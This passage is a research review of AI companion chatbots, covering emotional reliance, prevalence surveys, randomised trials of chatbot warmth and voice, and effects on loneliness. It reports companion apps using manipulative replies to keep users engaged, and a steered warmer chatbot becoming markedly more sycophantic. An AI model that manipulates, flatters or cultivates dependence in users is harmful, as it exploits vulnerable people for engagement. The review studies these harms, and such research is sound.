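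It is less certain whether companies intend these tactics. Most of the five apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit from longer sessions, and De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference from Flourish to the apps' different purposes. But they saw only the replies, not the instructions given to the models. On sites that offer millions of user-made characters, a line about seizing someone's wrist could come from romantic fiction in a model's training data. Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies. The tactics may not be profitable, since in a final experiment they made people more inclined to abandon the app.

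### Do people drift into reliance?

Shi and colleagues argue that emotional reliance more often begins by accident, with a general assistant, than with the case lawmakers tend to picture, in which a lonely person downloads a companion app to find a friend. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email to a manager and mentions how miserable the job has become. The reply is kinder than they expected, and the next time something goes wrong, they think of the assistant sooner and their friends later. In *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan conjectures a similar path from practical use to conversation, then companionship, then dependence.

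Some evidence suggests that people who first use a chatbot for practical help can come to treat it as a companion. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. The analysis does not show what share of people who ask a chatbot for help with emails end up with a companion. Researchers would have to follow a large group of new users from their first practical request to find out.

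There is better evidence for the middle of the path. In a study run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Before and after this period, they said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal matters | down 10.3% | up 11.6% |
| Anything they liked | down 5.4% | up 9.5% |
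| Non-personal matters | almost no change | almost no change |

So personal conversation seems to make people want more of it, even when the chatbot has no special instructions to be supportive. In the last row, a month of daily use had almost no effect on people who kept to impersonal subjects, so practical use is a risk only if it turns personal. The study assigned some participants to have personal conversations instead of waiting to see who would choose them. The group that could talk about anything most closely resembles ordinary use.

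Whether people come to depend on the system remains untested. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a stated preference may not match what people do. Someone who would now rather tell ChatGPT about a bad day may still tell her husband too, and a change of a few minutes a day falls far short of struggling without the system.

If the argument is right, rules that cover only companion apps will miss most of the people affected. Shi and colleagues propose that assistants notify users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support. This could help some people notice a habit forming, but a notification that appears just after someone says they are miserable might feel like a rebuke.

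### How many people?

Estimates of how many people form attachments to chatbots depend heavily on the survey questions. A Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, which De Freitas summarises, asked about AI companions. The UK's AI Security Institute asked a representative sample about any emotional use of AI, as Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals* reports. Ofcom's newest survey, from August and September 2026, asked 2,004 British children and their parents about chatbots in general, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026).

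| What the figure counts | Among whom | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used an AI companion | US teenagers, 2025 | 72% | De Freitas |
| Use one at least a few times a month | US teenagers, 2025 | 52% | De Freitas |
| Use one daily | US teenagers, 2025 | 13% | De Freitas |
| Ever used AI for emotional support, company or social interaction | UK public | about 33% | Briefly |
| Use AI for emotional purposes weekly | UK public | nearly 10% | Briefly |
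| Use AI for emotional purposes daily | UK public | 4% | Briefly |
| Have turned to AI for emotional support | US users of AI | about 25% | Shi and colleagues |
| Use a chatbot for company or someone to talk to | UK chatbot users aged 8–17, 2026 | 9% | Children of the Digital Age |
| Interactions that involve emotional support | ChatGPT and Claude | about 3% | Shi and colleagues |

A campaigner could accurately quote 72% and a company 3%, because the figures count different things. The last row counts interactions, using the two companies' reports on their own products, while the other rows count people. Suppose 100 users each have 100 conversations. If 25 of them each have 12 emotional conversations and the rest have none, a quarter of users have sought support, but only 3% of conversations involved it. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, a 2025 paper, notes that knowledge of companionship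 with general assistants rests on 2025 studies by OpenAI and Anthropic that mostly covered text. It recommends that the British government's institute ask developers what share of use is for companionship.

Ofcom's 9% also covers only children who had used a chatbot. About 81% of the children surveyed had done so in the previous six months, so roughly 7% of all those surveyed had used one for company. (*Children of the Digital Age* gives the 81% for ages 8 to 17, whereas Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives it for 11 to 17.) Companionship is far less common than homework, which 53% of the young users mentioned. But a child who asks a chatbot why a friend has stopped speaking to her may not think of that as company, so the survey could miss some of the conversations that matter most. The 9% is an average, and Internet Matters (2025), a British child-safety organisation,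 found that vulnerable children were more likely than others to use chatbots for companionship.

Ofcom published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), on the same day in November as the children's figures. According to Children of the Digital Age, the paper considers risks beyond individual harmful messages. The children's survey measured what children reported doing and could not show whether it harmed them.

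None of the figures in the table measures dependence, because people can use a chatbot often without needing it. The over-reliant behaviour that Nguyen and colleagues counted is closer to dependence, but their volunteers all used companion apps. The AI Security Institute also found many posts in a Reddit forum that showed signs of withdrawal, such as anxiety, during Character.AI outages. Those posts show that some users are distressed when they lose access, but not how common this is, because users who weren't distressed left no posts to count.

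Attachment also depends on the kind of product. De Freitas describes surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except family, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. The typical bond with a general assistant is therefore much weaker, but general assistants have far more users. If 1% of a billion users became attached to a general assistant, that would be 10 million people, four times Replika's roughly 2.5 million users. If 0.1% of the billion became dependent, that would be a million people.

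Shares that small are also hard to measure. Suppose 0.1% of a company's billion users are dependent, and the company scans all of them with a classifier that catches every dependent person but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag the million dependent users along with almost 10 million who are not, so more than nine in ten of the people flagged would be false alarms. The company might then report that 1.1% of its users showed signs of dependence, about 11 times the true share. A less sensitive classifier could miss enough dependent users to make the estimate too low.

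## Do randomised trials show that chatbots cause attachment?

Two four-week trials randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot to test whether its behaviour made them feel close to it, which surveys cannot show. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, friendlier versions left people somewhat sadder when the conversations ended. In the other, researchers at MIT and OpenAI varied whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what they talked about, and detected no effect on emotional dependence.

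### How to set a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot warmer by changing the model's internal workings with a steering vector. They could have told it to be warm in its written instructions, but a participant can undo this by typing "act more like a tool", and the researchers then no longer know which version that person is using.

As a language model reads a conversation, each of its layers represents every word, or fragment of a word, as a long list of numbers, which influence what the model writes next. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer:

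new numbers = old numbers + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) is the dose. To find v, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 examples, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They then adjusted v, without changing the model, until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

If a user writes that a job interview went badly, a chatbot with a positive dose might reply that its heart sank, while one with a negative dose might list four ways to prepare for the next interview.

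The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A dose of 0 leaves the model as its developer released it. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the dose and the replies stayed coherent. Kirk and colleagues also simulated users who demanded a different manner halfway through a conversation. Strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on written instructions moved by about 4.

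As a side effect, the vector also made the model more sycophantic. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a somewhat wider range of doses than the trial used. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more eager to return to a chatbot when it agreed with them, but not when its tone was friendly. Some of the apparent effect of warmth in this trial may therefore be due to sycophancy.

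### What a month with the warmer versions did

Of the 2,028 adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation, with about 400 at each dose. They talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, which adds up to little more than three hours at most over the month. Kirk and colleagues also decided at random whether each person would discuss personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot would remember earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started reached the final session. Dropout rates were similar across versions of the chatbot, so dropout is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

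The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

| What participants rated from 0 to 100 | Warmer versions minus colder versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for problems, decisions or advice | +2.7 |
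| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI seems | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |

The main measure of attachment was how far participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The average answer was a little below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was not distressed. The warmer versions of the chatbot moved people from mild disagreement towards neutrality, or from neutrality towards mild agreement. The chatbot's behaviour therefore had a real effect on sadness, but these answers are a long way from showing that people struggled without it.

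In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warmer versions, and the rest from people coming to like the colder ones. Companies that train chatbots on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people want this warmth in the long run.

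Sadness, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. They were also about to lose a paid activity, which may in itself have made some of them sad, but people in every group faced that loss. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks went on, and this feeling declined fastest with the warmer versions. Borrowing a distinction from addiction research, Kirk and colleagues say that people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

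Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's heavy displays of emotion and claims to have lived a life put people off, much as an almost-human robot can seem eerie. Because the two peaks coincide, a company that adjusted its chatbot only to be liked would end up near the dose that produced the most attachment, even if nobody there wanted users to become attached.

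Kirk and colleagues tested where commercial products fall on this scale by giving 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and the scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, more than halfway from the default version of the trial's model to the peak. The prompts were designed to bring out such behaviour, so the scores are little evidence of how chatbots answer practical questions, such as how to use a spreadsheet. The audit also doesn't cover models released in 2026.

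### Memory, goodbyes and well-being

Kirk and colleagues' test of memory is relevant to the EU's proposed KIDS Act, which would limit what chatbots remember about minors. Participants whose chatbot had a memory gave it 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 from those whose chatbot had none. Memory did not make the chatbot more appealing, and it had little or no effect on most other outcomes. It moved people about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend, whereas relationship-seeking behaviour moved them 14.5. Warmer chatbots seemed more personalised even when they had no memory. The trial lasted a month and included only adults, so memory might matter more to a 13-year-old over a year. Still, it suggests that regulators who want to reduce attachment should consider how a chatbot talks before considering its memory.

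People can misjudge their own feelings, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers were about to close and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9).

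Some of those goodbyes were surely politeness. To judge how many, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study in which 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes. Roughly 44% of people said goodbye after a month, compared with 28% after one session, which means the odds were about twice as high. This suggests that politeness does not explain all the goodbyes, although the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

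The goodbye test is weaker evidence that warmth was responsible. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth, but they were also common with the coldest version, so the warmer and colder versions did not differ significantly overall. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Perhaps some people wanted a proper ending and got a curt reply. The evidence that warmer chatbots cause more attachment is mainly what people said about their feelings.

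The extra attachment brought no measurable benefit. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (well-being, anxiety and depression) and one for social health (loneliness and social contact). The warmer and colder versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the margins of error make an effect much larger than 0.1 standard deviations unlikely in either direction. The warmer versions lifted people's mood slightly more just after a conversation, but this difference also shrank over the month.

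The topic made a small difference. People who spent the month discussing personal matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. Compared with the single-session study, the policy group had improved slightly and the personal group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit more than direct harm, though the comparison with the single-session study again lacks random assignment.

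### One more person in 23

Averages can hide a minority who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also tracked each participant's ratings over the month. About 45% liked the chatbot more over time and grew sadder to leave it, as people might with any pleasant company. For 18%, both liking and sadness declined, and 14% liked it more without growing sadder. The remaining 23% liked it less but grew sadder to leave it, which Kirk and colleagues consider a possible sign of developing dependence.

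The pattern was more common with the warmer versions, with an odds ratio of 1.28. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. To see what 1.28 means for actual people, one needs the risk in the group with the colder versions. About 21% fits the published figures:

- odds with a colder version: 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266
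- odds with a warmer version: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340
- risk with a warmer version: 0.340 / 1.340 = 0.254, or about 25%
- difference in risk: 0.254 − 0.210 = 0.044
- number needed to harm: 1 / 0.044 = about 23

If 23 people used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more of them would show the pattern. Epidemiologists use this figure, the number needed to harm, because it is easier to picture than an odds ratio and takes account of how common the problem already is. If only 1% of people showed the pattern with a colder chatbot, the same odds ratio of 1.28 would give a number needed to harm of about 360.

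There was one additional case for a smaller number of people when Kirk and colleagues combined warmth with personal conversation, as AI companions usually do. For every 11 people in this group, one more showed the pattern than among people who debated policy with a colder version. The statistical evidence was also much stronger, since chance alone would produce a result like this about once in 500 trials, compared with once in 40 for warmth by itself.

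"Harm" is a strong word for what these people experienced, because the classification depends only on whether each rating rose or fell. Someone whose liking fell from 72 to 70 while their sadness rose from 40 to 42 would count as harmed. The warmer versions also started out more appealing, so they had further to fall, and part of the difference may just be novelty wearing off. The result does not show that there is one new dependent user for every 23 customers.

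### The ChatGPT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the 28-day MIT and OpenAI trial of 981 people, in which those who discussed personal matters became more willing to confide in an AI. The trial also measured emotional dependence directly. It divided people into nine groups, combining three kinds of topic with three ways of talking to ChatGPT: typing, speaking to a voice with a professional manner, and speaking to a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice.

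The latest version of the paper reports no significant effect of these conditions on dependence, problematic use, loneliness or time spent with other people. In the first version, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues led with the finding that voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. Articles based on that version may therefore give a different impression.

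The early benefit may have come from the analysis, which compared people who had spent similar amounts of time with ChatGPT. But the condition affected how long people used it. Those who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and those with the engaging voice averaged 6.16. Six minutes a day was therefore about normal for a voice user but well above normal for someone typing, who was probably unusually fond of the chatbot to begin with. Comparing two such people would make voice look protective even if it had no effect. Comparing everyone in each group, however long they used the chatbot, avoids this problem.

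Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, including greater dependence. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, but one averaged nearly 28. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the subject but let people decide how long to talk, so this finding is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. People inclined to depend on a chatbot may talk to it for longer. A trial could test whether longer use creates dependence by randomly limiting some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

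### Why the results differ

The trials varied different things. Kirk and colleagues compared versions of a chatbot that differed widely in the behaviour they suspected of causing attachment, and some were colder than a company would be likely to sell. Everyone in the other trial used ChatGPT, and even the version with a professional voice was a fluent, patient assistant that answered whenever they liked. If people become attached because a chatbot seems to care about them, switching from typing to speaking might leave most of the cause unchanged.

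The trials also measured different outcomes. People can easily agree that they feel a little sad when a week's conversations end, but Fang and colleagues asked about needing the chatbot and being distressed without it. The average score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who have only grown fond of a chatbot may score low on a scale that detects severe dependence.

The timing of the first measurement could matter too. Participants first answered the dependence questions at the end of week 1, according to OpenAI's companion report on the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Fang and colleagues' March analysis adjusted for those answers. If the engaging voice had made people more dependent within a few days and the difference had then held steady, the adjustment would have removed most of that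 difference. Kirk and colleagues also began measuring sadness after a week, but they compared the groups' levels directly, so an early effect would still show.

The number of participants is a weaker explanation. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people on each side of their main comparison, while Fang and colleagues had about 330 using each mode. If voice raised dependence by a fifth of a standard deviation, a simple comparison of two groups of 330 would still detect the effect about three times in four.

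The findings are therefore compatible. A chatbot that acts as if it wants a relationship produces a little more attachment than one that acts distant, while any effect of using voice instead of text was too small for the ChatGPT trial to detect. Neither trial shows how much attachment comes from using a chatbot at all, because neither randomly assigned anyone to go without one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or a day, but their main outcome was loneliness. The same design could measure attachment if researchers asked people each day how much they missed the chatbot itself, not only its help with their work.

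### Attachment, addiction or neither?

Some psychologists doubt that the bonds people form with robots and chatbots are attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a critical review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accept that these connections can be meaningful, but conclude that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement.

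The trial by Kirk and colleagues is open to the same objection. Sadness at parting matches one of the four markers of attachment that De Freitas lists, and wanting to bring problems to the chatbot between sessions is close to another, turning to it for comfort. But Kirk and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot gave anyone the confidence to do other things, or whether people wanted that particular chatbot or would have been equally happy with another. Many people are sad when a good television series ends, but few psychologists would call them attached to it in Bowlby's sense.

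Harvard's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents De Freitas's opposing view that attachment theory already explains these relationships. In Harvard's summary, AI companions invite a bond more strongly than objects or celebrities do because they offer instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection. On this view, we should expect people to become attached to them.

The best evidence for De Freitas's side comes from people who lose a companion they have chosen. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports that some users grieve when a company updates their companion's personality. These users still have an app that talks to them, perhaps a better one, so they are grieving for a particular character. Their grief is hard to explain as ordinary enjoyment, which answers the part of the objection about television. But it does not show what caused the bond,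 and grieving users may be rare. The trial by Kirk and colleagues identified a cause but found mostly mild feelings. To conclude that relationship-seeking behaviour also causes the strongest bonds, we have to assume that the same process continues over months and years. That assumption is plausible, but neither kind of evidence establishes it.

Addiction fits the trial's results less well. Kirk and colleagues note that larger doses of most addictive substances tend to produce more dependence, but the strongest dose in their trial produced less attachment than the moderate one. Severe addiction also involves continuing despite damage to health or livelihood, and the trial found no such damage. Kirk and colleagues think it more likely that heavy use takes time away from better activities, though they acknowledge reports of serious harm among vulnerable users.

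Researchers often use the language of addiction, although no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots exists. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), a review of research on problematic AI use, describes many studies that look for signs such as tolerance and withdrawal. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) warns that scales adapted from behavioural addiction may not distinguish emotional dependence from dependence on a tool. For example, a translator who loses her AI system the night before a deadline and a man who loses his AI girlfriend could both report feeling anxious without AI. Other scales measure how strong a bond is without measuring whether the person depends on it.

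A better approach is to measure the strength of the bond separately from the trouble it causes. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), an editorial, proposes looking for people who repeatedly fail to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes, and whose distress lasts or disrupts their daily lives. For example, one person who scores highly on attachment might grieve for a fortnight after an update and then recover, while another might still be unable to work three months later. The editorial presents this pattern as a hypothesis, not an established disorder, and researchers have yet to show that it predicts anything that the strength of the bond and general dependence on AI don't already predict.

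Whether the problem is labelled addiction or attachment affects what companies and regulators should do. If it is addiction, it makes sense to limit time, as China's draft rules do by prompting users to pause after two hours. If it is attachment, the greater danger may be sudden loss, and a company should warn users well before it retires a model or changes a companion's personality. A time limit would not help someone who talks to a companion for ten minutes every night and would be devastated to lose it.

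## Does companionship with a chatbot relieve loneliness or worsen it?

On average, people feel less lonely after fifteen minutes with a friendly chatbot, but the relief doesn't seem to build up over time. Trials lasting two or three weeks found no lasting benefit, and in the largest four-week trial, people who talked to AI about personal matters every day became lonelier.

### Minutes and days

The best evidence that chatbots can quickly relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). People recruited online spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the same AI but believed it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after.

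| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| AI companion posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot did about as well as a human, but the human was an anonymous stranger typing on a crowdworking site, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. It also can't show that YouTube has no benefit, since 37 people are too few to rule out a small one.

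The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, though the check itself may have been confusing. They got similar results when they included those recruits.

Chatbots seem to relieve loneliness more when they show empathy. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes a further experiment in which an unhelpful chatbot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unemotional one reduced it slightly, and a helpful, empathetic one reduced it most. De Freitas and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to users feeling heard.

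They also ran a week-long study in which people talked for 15 minutes a day to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Talking to it kept reducing loneliness throughout the week. But someone whose loneliness falls from 40 to 33 during each conversation and returns to 40 by the next evening gets daily relief without becoming less lonely overall.

### Two to four weeks

*Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the relief accumulates. The study randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a first-year student they didn't know, some talked to a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to act like a caring friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in.

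*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, an account from the lead author's university, UBC, reports that only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Talking to Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. Students did report less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling, so a chatbot can evidently improve people's mood day after day and still leave them as lonely as before.

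Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and the students were indeed more likely to return a person's empathy than Sam's. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student might become a friend. A chatbot posing as a student would help to separate the two explanations, but deceiving lonely students for a fortnight would be hard to justify.

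Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The games were a sensible comparison because both tasks involve typing alone at a screen. Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which includes belonging and satisfaction with relationships. The Replika group wanted company and support more after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

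With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or more. It could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

Guingrich and Graziano also asked how human-like Replika seemed, for example whether it was conscious. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see it as more human-like. People who saw it as more human-like also reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, usually for the better, but their social health scores showed no such pattern. Perhaps seeing a chatbot as human-like mainly changes how much people think it helps. Or some people may just give high ratings to everything, which would explain why participants who attributed more of a mind to the word games also tended to say the games affected their social lives more.

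In the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). Those who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others, and ate more dinners alone. They had found the conversations pleasant, so good reviews of a companion app are weak evidence that it reduces loneliness.

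The trial's result is stronger evidence that the average effect was harmful than that it was large. When the researchers registered the trial as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), they expected that it could detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations.

The instructions may also have caused some of the harm, because they made people discuss personal matters every day. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a different 28-day trial, in which emotional support made up 43.1% of ChatGPT conversations among people assigned personal topics, but only 9.6% among people who could talk about anything. The French participants may therefore have dwelt on their troubles much more than they would have chosen to. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". A third group that kept a diary about personal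 matters would have helped show how much of the harm came from the AI.

Giving up AI seems to reduce loneliness slightly. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely than people who gave it up for a day, by about 0.10 standard deviations, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 46th. They also saw people in person more often. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

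Companionship probably explains little of this, since 84.4% of the participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. In 7.7% of written responses, people who had given up AI said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from it. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet doesn't ask a colleague, and so misses a chance to talk. However, the participants knew how long they had to go without AI, and some may have expected a long break to do them good. The researchers gave the comparison group a one-day break partly to reduce this problem.

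If chatbots do harm mainly by replacing time with other people, a chatbot's manner might not matter much. That would fit the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmer and colder chatbots had similar effects on social health.

### A year

Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to use an AI companion for a year, so the longer studies follow people who chose their own habits. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) writes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this use may worsen loneliness over time.

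In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers argue that chatbots may be displacing human company.

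The effect through reduced contact with other people would be tiny, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced friends or people with few friends turned to chatbots. Nearly 63% of the original participants were missing by then, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. People with lower well-being were more likely to return, while intensive users were less likely to. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but this can't fully make up for the missing responses.

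### How an association became a cause

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the study that journalists cite most often for the claim that AI companions make people lonely. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and measured everything only once. The well-being score combined six questions, one of them about loneliness. 237 participants also donated 4,664 chat sessions containing 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

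The researchers identified companionship in three ways, and each was associated with lower well-being after they adjusted for age, relationship status, intensity of use and other factors.

| Sign of companionship | How common it was | Coefficient for well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Naming it as the main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of participants | −0.48 |
| Describing a chatbot as a friend, partner or similar | 51.0% of participants | −0.32 |
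| Having a larger share of companionship sessions in donated chats | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 |

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored lower than other users by about as much as single people scored below people in relationships (coefficients of −0.48 and −0.47 in the same analysis).

More intensive chatbot use was associated with higher well-being overall (coefficient 0.27), but not among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship. In the model that allowed the association to differ for these users, their coefficient was about zero (0.30 − 0.31), compared with 0.30 for other users. Heavier companionship users therefore had about the same well-being as lighter ones.

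More worryingly, among people who used chatbots for companionship, those more willing to confide in them had lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). But the pattern was clear only when the researchers relied on people's stated main reason for using chatbots.

All of these results could arise because unhappy people seek companionship and have more troubles to confide. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot establish causality". The coverage was less careful. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* reports that users with few friends "felt more lonely after" seeking support from chatbots, although a single survey can't show how lonely they were before. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being*, states that chatbot use "has directly led to psychological harm" and classes the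 finding as an incident. AI generated that text, and a note on the page says it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but a company or regulator counting incidents could easily take the entry as evidence of harm.

### Who might benefit, and who is at risk?

Isolated adults might gain the most, since a chatbot can't displace company they don't have. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author of the student trial, told UBC that chatbot companions could be valuable for people such as the elderly, who may have fewer chances to meet others than students do. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Such a pilot needs a comparison group, because people often join when they feel at their worst and some would have recovered anyway.

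The survey evidence is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues found that people with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, but found no sign that this made up for having a small network. The typical user may not be isolated, though. In France, people who use AI for emotional support, friendship or romance have more active social lives than average but still feel lonely, according to the research institute Crédoc. If they are lonely because their relationships disappoint them, an endlessly patient chatbot might comfort them or make their friends seem worse by comparison.

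There is even less evidence about adolescents, because the participants in these trials and surveys were adults or university students. A 14-year-old has had less practice at friendship and may find it harder to recognise when a chatbot is flattering or manipulating them. But a teenager who is afraid to tell anyone at home that he is gay may have nobody else to talk to. We can't tell from average results for adults which effect is larger among adolescents.

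A single reply can do the most good or harm when the user is in crisis. In the donated chats that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 18.0% of the conversations in which users disclosed highly personal matters involved suicidal thoughts. The researchers warn that a poor response could delay someone in seeking help, but they also cite work suggesting that chatbots have contributed to suicide prevention. A trial with a few hundred participants will include too few crises to show how often either happens.

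### When a companion changes or disappears

Users who grieve when a companion changes may not know why it changed. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a new paywall, a content rule or an unannounced update can alter the relationship without the user knowing that the company made a decision.

In February 2023, Replika's maker stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role-play. Some users said that a loving partner had turned cold overnight, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. The company restored the feature the next month for people who had joined before the change. Like the posts about Character.AI's outages, these reactions show that the distress can be serious but not how common it is.

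Participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues went without their AI for two weeks and became slightly less lonely. They had agreed to the break, knew when it would end and mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Their situation was very different from that of someone who loses an AI partner without warning, so the trial is not evidence that companies can safely withdraw companions.

### What the lawsuits allege

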